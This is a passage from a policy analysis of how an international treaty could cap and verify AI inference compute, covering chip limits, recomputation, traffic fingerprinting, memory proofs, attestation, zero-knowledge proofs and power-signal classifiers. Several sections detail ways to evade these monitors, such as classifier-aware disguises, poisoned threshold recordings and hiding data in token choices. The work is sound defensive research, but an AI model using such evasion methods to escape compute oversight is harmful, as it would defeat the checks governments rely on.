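Limits on which chips may connect are even less mature. Ansari calls on-chip versions speculative, though limits on cluster size could come sooner. One American idea was to allow less than 1 GB/s between a chip and anything outside its authorised group. This would obstruct many kinds of training, but it would have almost no effect on inference, because 1 GB/s can carry the text of five million agents at 200 bytes a second each. Connection limits can restrict the size of model a group of chips can run, but they cannot keep agents from cooperating.

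Power limits need only meters and switches, which every data centre has, but a fixed limit allows more compute as chips become more efficient. At the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Google's Omaha site, a 100 MW limit would allow about 84,000 H100-equivalents now and, on Epoch's projections, about 229,000 by late 2028. Cutting the power altogether is more dependable. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as the last resort if all other checks leave doubt, and it works best if the treaty has concentrated the chips in a few monitored facilities.

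All of these devices are weaker if a government expels the inspectors and takes over the hardware.

| Device | Maturity | After a government takes over the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Provider rate limits | In use | It can remove them at once |
| Metered licences | Needs research, then years to spread | Chips slow down when the allowance ends, unless it defeats the check |
| Connection limits | Speculative on the chip, sooner for whole clusters | On-chip limits remain, but text still gets through |
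| Power limits | Meters and switches exist | It can reconnect the supply or bring generators |

Of the four, only metered licences would keep restraining inference after a takeover, which is a good reason to fund the research. They could be useful even if they were breakable. Ansari argues that a state laboratory could edit or probe individual chips, but hardly thousands of them. A hidden flaw the state had planted in the design or at the factory would be more serious, because it could free a whole production run at once.

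Short licences would limit what a government could do after a takeover, but they would make every data centre dependent on whoever signs them. Countries that import chips would be giving a foreign government the power to shut down computing that their hospitals and banks rely on. Requiring several governments to sign would reduce that fear, but one of them might refuse for reasons unrelated to AI.

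### How efficiency wears down a cap

A fixed cap on FLOP allows more capability every year, because better software does the same work with fewer operations. If the compute needed for inference fell threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use for training, a cap that started at 10^20 FLOP/s would have to drop to

10^20 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s

after three years to hold capability at the same level. That is about 3,700 H100s instead of 100,000.

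Inference may be getting cheaper faster than training. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That cost, in dollars, is the number of operations times the price of each. Cheaper hardware lowers only the price per operation, so it does not weaken a cap set in FLOP.

An older figure in *Keep the Future Human* can be used to roughly separate the two. Historically, the same hardware performance has cost about 30% less each year, so the price of an operation has fallen by a factor of 1.4 a year. Dividing 13 by 1.4 leaves a factor of about 9 for everything else. If hardware prices now halve every year, the remainder is 6.5.

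Even that remainder is too high for a FLOP cap, because it includes larger batches, shorter number formats and thinner profit margins, which lower prices without reducing the number of operations. Larger batches and shorter number formats would still weaken a cap set in H100-equivalent hours. The rate for a FLOP cap is therefore probably below nine. It could be well below that on the hardest tasks, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed about as many tokens as older ones on two difficult benchmarks. The table shows how much the results depend on this rate.

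| Years after signing | Cap if efficiency triples yearly | Cap if it rises ninefold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^19 (33,000) | 1.1 × 10^19 (11,000) |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^19 (11,000) | 1.2 × 10^18 (1,200) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^18 (3,700) | 1.4 × 10^17 (140) |

A falling cap is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten found that undeclared sites become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cap that started at 100,000 would fall to 10,000 in a little over two years at the slower rate and in about one year at the faster rate. After that, a single site too small for satellites to detect reliably could exceed the cap.

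A compute cap has to be lowered repeatedly as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same results. In Aguirre's plan, the international agency could do this. MIRI would give the job to a technical body whose director-general could change key thresholds in an emergency, for up to 30 days before the United States and China had to approve. Without such a power, a threshold can go out of date, and the EU's still has its 2023 value. A treaty could instead schedule the reductions, such as a threefold cut every year, but algorithms don't improve that regularly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would equal almost two years of scheduled cuts.

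MIRI's proposed restrictions on research are partly meant to slow this erosion at its source. They would be hard to verify, and Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

If a treaty caps the use of chips but lets states keep buying them, the growing stock creates a separate problem. At the growth rate in Gan's model, a state would have 16 times as many chips after two years, most of them idle or doing permitted work, and could put them all to use on the day it left the treaty. Gan applies this to a pause in AI development between a leading country and a rival six months behind. A rival that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader, but two years later it would need less than six. The other side therefore has less time to notice and respond, and has to spend more on monitoring. The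 pause stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These times depend on assumed payoffs, but the example is a good argument for capping the stock of chips as well as their use.

### What a cap would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. For an inference cap, the size of these losses depends mostly on whether the cap limits a country's total inference compute or only the largest systems.

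A system that ran at Aguirre's limit for a month would perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Google's announced token use in October 2025 would have taken the same amount of compute if the average token passed through 100 billion parameters. Aguirre's limit would not have affected that use, because the tokens came from a vast number of unrelated requests. A national allowance of 10^25 FLOP a month would have covered 4% of the compute.

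Even that allowance could cover medicine. If a consultation takes 10,000 tokens, 10^25 FLOP is enough for five billion consultations a month with the same model. But a cap below demand would raise the price, and an advertising company might outbid a hospital. A government could reserve part of its allowance for health care, but it would then have to check which requests were medical. MIRI's draft explicitly permits research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery. That helps a laboratory with a specialised model more than one whose scientists rely on a general-purpose agent.

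Defensive security might suffer most from a national total. Suppose a government wants to search 100,000 widely used programs for flaws, with ten attempts on each at about 10^20 FLOP per attempt, the earlier estimate for a 50-million-token run. The search would take 10^26 FLOP, or ten months of the allowance. Under a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s per system instead, it could finish in 12 days. An attacker who makes ten attempts on one program needs a hundred-thousandth as much compute as the government. An exemption for defenders would be easy to abuse, because searching for flaws to repair looks the same as searching for flaws to exploit.

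Supporters of a cap can argue that it only needs to limit the largest concentrated uses. Aguirre expects the rules to apply to a few major companies and fairly large clusters, and to require no access to anyone's data or models. This is right at first, since 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, and very few organisations have that many working on one problem.

The reply gets weaker as the cap falls. After three years of threefold annual gains, the limit would be 3,700 H100-equivalents. If hardware prices also fell by 30% a year, that much computing power would cost about $38 million, which many companies, universities and hospital groups could afford. Cheaper hardware lets more people reach a FLOP cap, though it does not change what the cap permits. Ansari cites Puri's warning that lowering thresholds far enough to stop attacks by small models would disrupt many harmless academic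 and business uses. After about eight years, the limit would be 16 H100-equivalents, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

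## Checking that declared chips ran the declared inference

Wherever the cap is set, inspectors have only the operator's own account of what its declared chips did. The main proposal for testing the operator's logs is recomputation, in which inspectors rerun a random sample of the reported requests on computers they trust and see whether they get the same outputs.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between showing that an operator's declarations are accurate and showing that its declared chips did nothing else. Recomputation provides good evidence of accuracy but much less evidence about work that the operator left out of its log.

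### One request from start to finish

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a complete system for checking that declared chips ran the declared inference. Nobody has yet built the whole system, and the paper is a working draft from MIRI in which Cankaya asks experts to look for mistakes.

Suppose a customer sends a 5,000-token prompt to a model at a declared site, and the model writes a 600-token answer. The operator has already committed to the model by giving the verifier a hash of its weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. The hash does not reveal the weights, but the operator cannot later pass off another model as the declared one.

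The request enters through a cable on which the verifier has installed a tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The tap cannot match bytes to customers. It computes a hash for each group of data packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. A glass splitter in the fibre gives the operator a copy of whatever the tap sends, so the operator can confirm that it sends nothing but hashes. The operator stores the traffic and logs which hashes belong to which request.

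Weeks later, the verifier draws a random sample of hashes that includes the one for this request. The operator has to bring the stored traffic to an isolated audit room inside its data centre. Computers there confirm that the traffic matches the hash the verifier has held all along. They then run the prompt through the declared model, compare the result with the recorded answer, and release a short verdict.

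The two sides have to agree on whose computers will do the checking. Ansari describes an earlier proposal by Shavit, for training runs, in which the two sides would choose a neutral cluster that both trust. Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same chips. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty would accept, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's plan, the operator, the verifier and a third party therefore each bring their own machines, and a verdict is released only if the machines agree. Ordinary AI chips can run the model, provided that a much simpler trusted device compares the outputs and the AI chips have no information about which answer the operator claimed.

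If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. A recomputed answer that differs from the record is more ambiguous, because the operator may have lied about the model or something may have broken. If the parties' own machines disagree, there is no verdict until someone finds out why. Cankaya leaves the rules for these investigations to negotiators. These rules may be the hardest part to write, because they must keep operators from excusing every mismatch as a glitch without treating every glitch as cheating, which would wreck the treaty.

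### What each party reveals

| Information | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights and traffic | Operator and verifier |
| General labels, such as "answer to a prompt" or "file download" | Operator, and the verifier if the operator agrees |
| The verifier's choice of sample | Both, once the operator can no longer change the record |
| Prompts, answers, weights and software details | Operator and the machines in the audit room |
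| Verdict | Both |

The verifier learns very little from this exchange. But the audit room's machines, some of which are a rival's, hold the operator's most valuable secrets, and Cankaya accepts practically no leakage from the room. The room could be as small as three racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

The check also affects customers, because the operator must keep their prompts and answers for as long as the verifier may ask for them. This conflicts with the zero-retention contracts that some customers have. A cap on quantity could otherwise work without stored text, so negotiators would have to decide whether the extra certainty justifies keeping it. They could also set a short period for challenges so that the text is stored for less time.

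### Why the same request can give different answers

Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it instead adds the two small numbers first and then adds their sum to 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

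An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests are in the same batch. The order slightly changes the result, which can change which token the model picks next when two candidates are almost tied. The model then generates every later token from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different answers.

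An inspector who treated every mismatch as cheating would therefore regularly accuse honest operators. But any tolerance for innocent mismatches also lets some dishonest ones through. An operator might run a compressed version of the declared model that uses less compute, or smuggle information out of the site through its choices between nearly tied tokens.

### Comparing tokens with DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues reduced this freedom by fixing the random numbers. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the verifier generate the noise from the same seed, they should almost always pick the same token. When they don't, DiFR measures the gap:

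δ = (s_v + T g_v) − (s_o + T g_o)

Here s is the model's score for a token as the verifier computes it, g is the noise, and T is the temperature, which sets how random the output is. The subscript v marks the token the verifier would have chosen, and o marks the token the operator reported. Rounding could easily explain the difference between totals of 12.31 and 12.30, but almost certainly not the difference between 12.3 and 8.1. A single token is rarely enough to decide, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

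The verifier can feed the whole recorded text through the model at once, which often gives three to five times the throughput of generating the answer again one token at a time.

The team tested three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, in nine configurations that each produced about a million tokens. Some configurations were honest but used different chips (Nvidia's A100 or H200), a different number of chips or different serving software. Others contained deliberate faults. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between operator and verifier. DiFR could tell a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

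The method did less well when the hardware differed. When the team pooled A100s and H200s as equally honest, the standard score for the largest model could no longer detect a small increase in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1. It could detect the increase when both sides used the same setup, and combining the gaps differently also made the increase detectable with the pooled hardware. One popular piece of serving software caused deviations about as large as those from the 8-bit storage, so the team left it out of the main honest group. A treaty would need a list of approved configurations for the same reason. Each addition to the list helps operators but widens the range of errors that inspectors have to accept.

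### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tried to eliminate the tolerance. Most of the variation that had seemed random was deterministic. Nvidia chips gave bit-identical results if five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the operator split the model across chips, the software versions and the batch size. This held even across different physical cards rented from different cloud companies. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, where certain software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

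Of the five, only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a model is running. Logging it takes one integer per step.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. It was tested on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters that has two main kinds of processing block. The program exactly reproduced the output of one kind on four types of chip: the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the other kind, the attention block, it matched all 71 million numbers that Cankaya compared for a text of 4,000 tokens. Under a treaty, a Chinese verifier could therefore in principle check the output of American H100s on processors made in China.

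Exact replay also makes rounding differences useful as evidence. A change in batch size usually alters the last digits of the results, so an operator that processes unreported requests alongside the reported ones may leave traces. But batch size stopped affecting the results when models read texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4's developers have also written software that gives the same result at any batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. This software makes replay simpler but removes the rounding differences that could reveal unreported requests.

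The emulator handles only dense models, and most frontier models are sparse. Several sparse models gave identical results in ordinary reruns on Nvidia chips, and Cankaya expects the emulator to extend to them. Nobody has yet shown the same for other makers' chips, although researchers have measured how some AMD chips round.

Software updates complicate these checks. Moving from one version of Nvidia's software to another changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%, so an operator would have to record every version it used, and the audit room would have to keep old versions working for as long as old requests could be challenged.

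Verification takes little compute. In Cankaya's example, the verifier replays 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters. This takes 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 11 hours on one H100 at 10% of its peak speed. Imitating the rounding on ordinary processors is slower, but about 30 of them could probably do it in a day.

### Fingerprinting all the traffic

A replay can test only the requests in the record, so the record has to be complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world.

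The gateway first overwrites packet fields that a sender can fill in freely, such as port numbers, because they could hide a message. It replaces them with random numbers that the operator and the verifier generate jointly, so neither side controls the result. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too. It then hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier, with a splitter for the operator as before.

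What remains is mostly the freedom in the model's own output. Using earlier work on replay with shared seeds, Cankaya and colleagues estimate it at about 0.1 bit per token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

In the worst case, with every chip fully in use and the operator controlling all the outputs, this would be enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

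The 0.1 bit is only about 0.5% of the maximum 17 bits a token can carry, but this is still a lot for a cap on inference, because a secret research project may need to send out only its conclusions. At that rate, sending a 100,000-token paper would take less than a tenth of a second. Exact replay would close most of this gap, which is the best reason to insist on it.

Cankaya and colleagues have not tested the gateway on hardware. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. However, other groups have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that work at that speed. The design assumes that guards and sensors have closed every other way for data to leave the building, including radio signals and power lines.

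In Cankaya's overview, the taps could instead surround separate groups of a few hundred chips. The target is for the whole retrofit to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has measured the cost at a working site.

### How many requests to check

If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

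1 − (1 − f)^n

As in the search for missing chips, if 1% of the declared inference is false, 300 samples give a 95% chance of catching it. The same chance takes about 3,000 samples if 0.1% is false, and about 30,000 if 0.01% is false.

The formula does not depend on the size of the site, which makes sampling very attractive for large data centres. An operator can hide more at a larger site, though, because the same percentage amounts to more tokens. A site with 20,000 H100s might process 15 trillion tokens a month, and 1% of that is 150 billion, more than OpenAI's agents wrote for the Navier–Stokes proof. To limit the false part to 1.5 billion tokens, the verifier would need the 30,000 samples. Replaying them at 6,000 tokens each would take about 100 of the site's 14.4 million monthly H100-hours.

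Repeating small checks also makes detection more likely. With 300 samples a month, a verifier has only a 26% chance of detecting a false share of 0.1% in any one month. Over a year of cheating at that rate, the chance rises to 97%.

The formula assumes that a check always detects a false record. If it detects only half of them, the verifier needs twice as many samples. One agent's job can also use more compute than a thousand short chats, so the verifier should sample records in proportion to their tokens or chip-hours.

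False alarms are a bigger problem for statistical methods than for exact replay, which should produce hardly any when the operator is honest. Karvonen and colleagues measured DiFR's performance at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, 30,000 tests of an honest operator would produce about 300 alarms, and real cheating in 0.01% of tests would add only three more. The verifier could pool the evidence or retest suspicious cases on matching hardware.

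### Work that matching outputs leave out

Even if every sampled answer matches, some of the chips could be doing something else. A hidden job that sends nothing out leaves no traffic to sample, so the verifier also needs to account for the chips' time. For a site with 10,000 H100s, that means accounting for 240,000 GPU-hours a day.

| Item | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 240,000 | 100% |
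| Reproduced inference | 200,000 | 83.3% |
| Shown to be idle | 30,000 | 12.5% |
| Unexplained | 10,000 | 4.2% |

The first number comes from the chip count. To get the second, the verifier replays a sample of the logged requests, measures how many GPU-hours they take in the operator's declared setup, and scales the result up to the whole log. The verifier needs separate evidence for the idle hours, such as power readings or the memory tests below.

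The unexplained hours may have gone into restarts, loading models or requests that failed halfway, but they are equivalent to 417 chips running all day. At 10% of peak speed, with a model of 100 billion active parameters, those chips could process about 18 billion tokens a day. At that rate, they would reach the Navier–Stokes project's 130 billion tokens in a little over a week.

The balance is also less precise than it looks. If the estimate for reproduced inference is off by 5% in either direction, the unexplained part could be anything from zero to 20,000 GPU-hours, or 8.3%. Replay shows that a model gives a certain answer, but it doesn't directly show how long the operator's chips took to produce it. An operator with something to hide would want the verifier to believe that its software is slow, because it could then use the overstated hours for other work. Rounding patterns could help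 by revealing the real batch size and software. According to Cankaya's overview, this kind of resource accounting still depends on work that other researchers have yet to publish.

A cap in chip-hours can avoid much of this by counting unexplained time as used. In the example, 210,000 GPU-hours would count against the operator's cap unless it could show that more of its chips were idle. If a single cap covered all use, the verifier would then need only the chip count and the proven idle time. Replay becomes necessary when the treaty sets different rules for different kinds of work, for instance by capping inference separately from training, exempting misuse monitoring, or letting states transfer use for particular customers.

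### Filling memory and keeping chips busy

An operator can show that a chip is idle by proving that its memory has no room for a model. In a proof of memory, the verifier has the operator fill the chip's memory with random-looking numbers, then asks for the contents of random locations. The answers must arrive faster than the machine could recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere.

The number of questions depends on the smallest gap the verifier needs to detect. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a rack with 100 chips of 192 GB each, where a hidden 1 GB model would take up about 0.005% of the memory. By the sampling formula, a verifier would need about 58,000 questions for a 95% chance of hitting the gap. At a millisecond each, they would take about a minute.

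Filling the memory takes much longer. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports that the engineering firm Amodo Design has tried it on a server with Nvidia H200s. The machine calculates the numbers itself from a short seed, and each one depends on many others. Because the server's main processor could perform about 40,900 steps in a millisecond, the team arranged the numbers so that recreating a missing one would take at least 65,536 steps. From these tests, samdorey estimates that filling the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. With 15 TB of disks included, it could take more than 24 hours, because disks become very slow once their fast section is full.

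If a wipe takes 43 minutes, wiping once a day would use 3% of the operator's chip time. Wiping every hour would leave 17 minutes of each hour for work. Moving the disks outside the monitored racks would avoid the longer delay, but the operator would then need another way to store and load its models.

A proof of work occupies the processor instead. The verifier sets a calculation that takes a known amount of computing and checks that the answers arrive on time. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) adapts such tasks to AI chips and tests whether their timing and memory use reveal how busy a chip is, without relying on secure hardware. It does not offer a finished protocol. Proof of work uses electricity and keeps the chip from serving customers, so it suits spare chips better than busy ones.

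*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives three thresholds for how good these measures have to be against a developer that secretly uses its inference chips to help with training. It concludes that reaching any one of them would probably make this use impractical with current algorithms.

| Measure | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for work or memory | More than 95% of computation | The developer might have 5% of its chips at hidden sites anyway |
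| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | Loading a new version of the model through a restricted connection takes hours |
| Recomputation of outputs | Less than 0.01% of output unaccounted for | Too little training data gets out to be useful |

The essay originally called it an open question whether anyone could meet these thresholds at short notice, since its author knew of no prototype that did. In a later note, the author thought developers could build the measures quickly and would probably have prototypes of some within months. Proof of memory and recomputation seemed the most workable.

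Published results do not yet meet the requirements. The estimated leak of 0.1 bit per token is about fifty times the 0.01% limit, and a 43-minute wipe is perhaps ten times too slow. The example site, with 4.2% of its time unexplained, would just pass the 95% test, but a 5% error in the estimate would make that uncertain.

The thresholds also apply to training, and only the 95% threshold is easy to apply to a cap on inference. A memory wipe deletes a secret model, but a state can still run extra research agents on the declared model, because the operator reloads that model after every wipe.

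### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation would avoid most of this effort by having the chip report what it runs. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its software and signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A feature called confidential computing also encrypts data moving to and from the chip, so other users of the machine can't read it.

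Baker and colleagues describe how this could produce certificates for each job. The operator would declare whether a job was training or inference and which parts of memory held the weights and the data. Attested software would then check the declaration. The certificates could cover every job, not just a sample, if the operator could not discard inconvenient certificates.

Checking inference with a secure processor is fast, and it works well enough when a customer wants to check on a cloud company. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for this purpose. Large models often don't fit into a secure processor's protected memory, so the provider runs the model on ordinary chips and commits to hashes of the intermediate results. The customer later picks a few blocks of layers, and the secure processor recomputes only those. But Jin and colleagues leave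 attacks on the secure processor out of scope, and those attacks are the main worry between rival states.

A state that owns a chip can keep it in a laboratory for years. According to *CloakLM* (2026), someone with physical access can read a model's weights directly from an AI chip's memory, even with confidential computing switched on. Reading the memory breaks secrecy but doesn't in itself forge a report. However, an owner who extracted the signing key could sign a false report claiming that the chip ran any software the owner chose. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes Nvidia's confidential computing as insufficient against adversaries with large resources.

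Distrust of the manufacturer adds to the problem. The United States might trust Nvidia's signature but fear that China had tampered with the chips at its own sites. China would distrust the signature on chips in American data centres, because the company vouching for them would be American. Cankaya therefore relies on guards, cameras and spot inspections, and treats seals and signing keys as only an extra layer.

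### Zero-knowledge proofs

An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a committed model produced a given output, without revealing the weights or the prompt. The verifier can check the proof in seconds and doesn't need to trust any chip. Having the chip in a laboratory doesn't help the operator fake a proof, because the security comes from mathematics.

| | Sampled replay | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
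|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier relies on | Its own machine in the audit room | The manufacturer, and a chip that nobody has altered | Mathematics |
| Extra computing | About as much as the original request, for each one checked | Small | Often hundreds of times the original request, for each one proved |
| Verifier's machines handle secrets | Yes | No | No |

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured the proving time for one layer of a model with seven billion parameters. Proving the layer took 341 times as long as running it on a text of 1,024 tokens, and 249 times as long on 2,048 tokens. At the longer length, proving 32 such layers would take about 25 minutes. Proving is slow because every number has to go through arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for, and the proof has to cover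 all the intermediate results.

Other systems are faster. Xia and colleagues list published proving times from about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, though the models and machines differ too much to compare directly. The company Attestable reports the fastest, 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. An earlier system needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model. At those two speeds, proving 300 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take between 9 and 200 chip-hours. That is practical for an occasional audit, but proving all inference is not, because at an overhead of 250 times, each working chip would need about 250 more to keep up.

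Most of these proof systems also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions. The proof therefore covers a close approximation of the computation, whose output may differ slightly from what the chips produced. Reproducing the chips' rounding in the proof would solve this, but nobody has shown how to do it with a reasonable amount of computation.

A valid proof also does not show that a large model ran. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider can keep a model's size and structure but choose weights that reduce the real work to that of a much smaller model. Under a cap, this would make the time balance misleading, because the operator could claim more GPU-hours for its declared inference than the work required and use the extra hours for something else.

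## Telling inference from training by power and network signals

Replayed outputs and proofs of computation both depend on what the operator has logged. But a chip draws current and exchanges data whenever it works, even when the operator doesn't log the work, and an inspector can measure both from outside. Workload classification uses these signals to infer what kind of work a chip is doing. Like replay, it matters mainly if a treaty has different rules for training and inference, as MIRI's draft does.

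### Why training looks different

Training runs a forward pass, as inference does, but also runs a backward pass and updates the weights, so it uses about three times as much energy per token (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The update does little arithmetic and probably spends most of its time waiting for memory, so the chip briefly draws less current.

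In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then exchange their corrections to the weights, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls about once a second. Chips that serve customers have no common rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. Network traffic differs even more, because training chips exchange corrections as big as the model itself, while inference chips mostly exchange text.

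Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to use these differences. The verifier can run examples of training and inference on its own chips, including any disguises it can think of, and build a classifier that separates them. Alternatively, inspectors can get temporary access to the operator's code, record the signals while the chips do permitted work, and later investigate anything that looks different. Recordings make hidden training much harder to disguise, because it has to look like a particular permitted job. But they also expose the operator's secrets to inspectors, who might have to live at the site for a time with limited contact with home.

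### Classifiers taught on examples

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, and sampled them once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but it mistook about 3% of the other work for training. At a site with 20,000 chips that ran only inference, it would wrongly flag about 600 chips at any moment. A verifier would therefore have to wait for repeated alarms or make the classifier less sensitive.

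The two researchers then invented disguises and retrained the classifier on them over five rounds. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had seen. They also trained it on all the disguises except one and tested it on that one, which is closer to what a real inspector would face. The hardest disguises exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked. One placed four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurement windows, so that neither window was mostly training. Another ran a copy of the classifier and paused the training whenever the copy's estimated probability of training was 30% or more. When the classifier had not seen a disguise of this kind before, it detected between 43% and 87% of the training. Training on several chips at once was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it.

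These results assume the readings are genuine. An operator controls the software that reports them and could replay old readings from real inference. Preventing this would require tamper-resistant counters and signed readings, which today's chips don't have.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200. They recorded the current 10 million times a second in five-second samples. The samples covered 17 open-weight models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models it had not been trained on.

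Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises: splitting the update into small pieces, slowing the chip down, mixing training with decoy inference, and diluting LoRA, a method that trains only a small addition to the model, with decoy inference. They too left out one disguise at a time. The classifier still caught at least 99% of the training under each of the first three disguises, but only 48 to 88% of the diluted LoRA, in which the update took up about 1% of the recording. Adding a rule that detects the update's dip in current raised this to at least 98%. However, they wrote the rule for diluted LoRA, so it might miss a new disguise.

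The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. At 69%, an operator needs a little over three times as many chip-hours for the same training, which a state with many inference chips might accept. A more basic gap is that the only inference in the experiment was reading prompts. The models never generated tokens one at a time, which takes up much of a chip's time in ordinary service.

### A check against recordings of permitted work

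*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the approach on 23.4 hours of recordings, using one H200 with a current probe and a small model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the work an operator might declare: reading prompts, writing tokens and sitting idle. The statistical model scores how unusual each five-second window looks. The threshold is the score exceeded by 5% of the windows in a separate recording of declared work.

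The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five disguises. In a longer test, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. An alarm started whenever three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. The monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, so the median covers the other 141.)

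The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip served requests, but 28 minutes of service is weak evidence, and Kimpson calculates that the true false-alarm rate during service could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 2,300 an hour at a site with 20,000 chips. Inspectors could not follow up that many, so a working system would have to combine evidence from many chips.

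An alarm also shows only that the chip ran something undeclared, so under a treaty it would be a reason to ask questions. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI software, and it flagged training that threw away all its updates and so produced no new model.

The check depends entirely on recordings that inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. Kimpson changed the recordings in several ways to test the effects.

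| Recordings | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes found | One in 8.8 hours |
| Idle time missing altogether | Flagged | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Idle time missing from the model but used to set the threshold | All 188 episodes missed | None |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold recording | Hardest disguise missed | Fewer than before |
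| Training makes up 7% of the model's recordings | Full fine-tuning missed | Fewer than before |

When idle time is missing, the failure is obvious because the alarm sounds almost constantly. The last three failures are silent. If idle time is used only to set the threshold, the model scores it as so unusual that the threshold rises above the scores of hidden training. An honest mistake by the inspectors could cause this.

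An operator could also cause a silent failure on purpose by running some training while the inspectors record. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold. Those 18 windows amount to 90 seconds in about half an hour, or just over 5%. Because the threshold is the level that 5% of windows exceed, it rose into the range of the training scores. The monitor then missed all the training under the hardest disguise to detect, in which training runs as a second process alongside inference and neither is slowed down.

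A verifier can check for silent failures by running known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. Ordinary training is enough to reveal the failure caused by idle time, because the monitor then flagged only 0.17% of it. But it would not reveal the failure caused by the 18 added windows, where the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and missed only disguised training. The test therefore has to use training that is as hard to detect as whatever the operator might be hiding.

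Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, which is the main reason to be cautious about the 99.9%. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did worst against such an operator. Kimpson also did not test diluted LoRA. The recordings can go out of date. In a smaller check, a reference recorded in a single session flagged 29% of honest token-writing from other days. Commercial sites often change their models and software, and each new kind of work would need a new recording.

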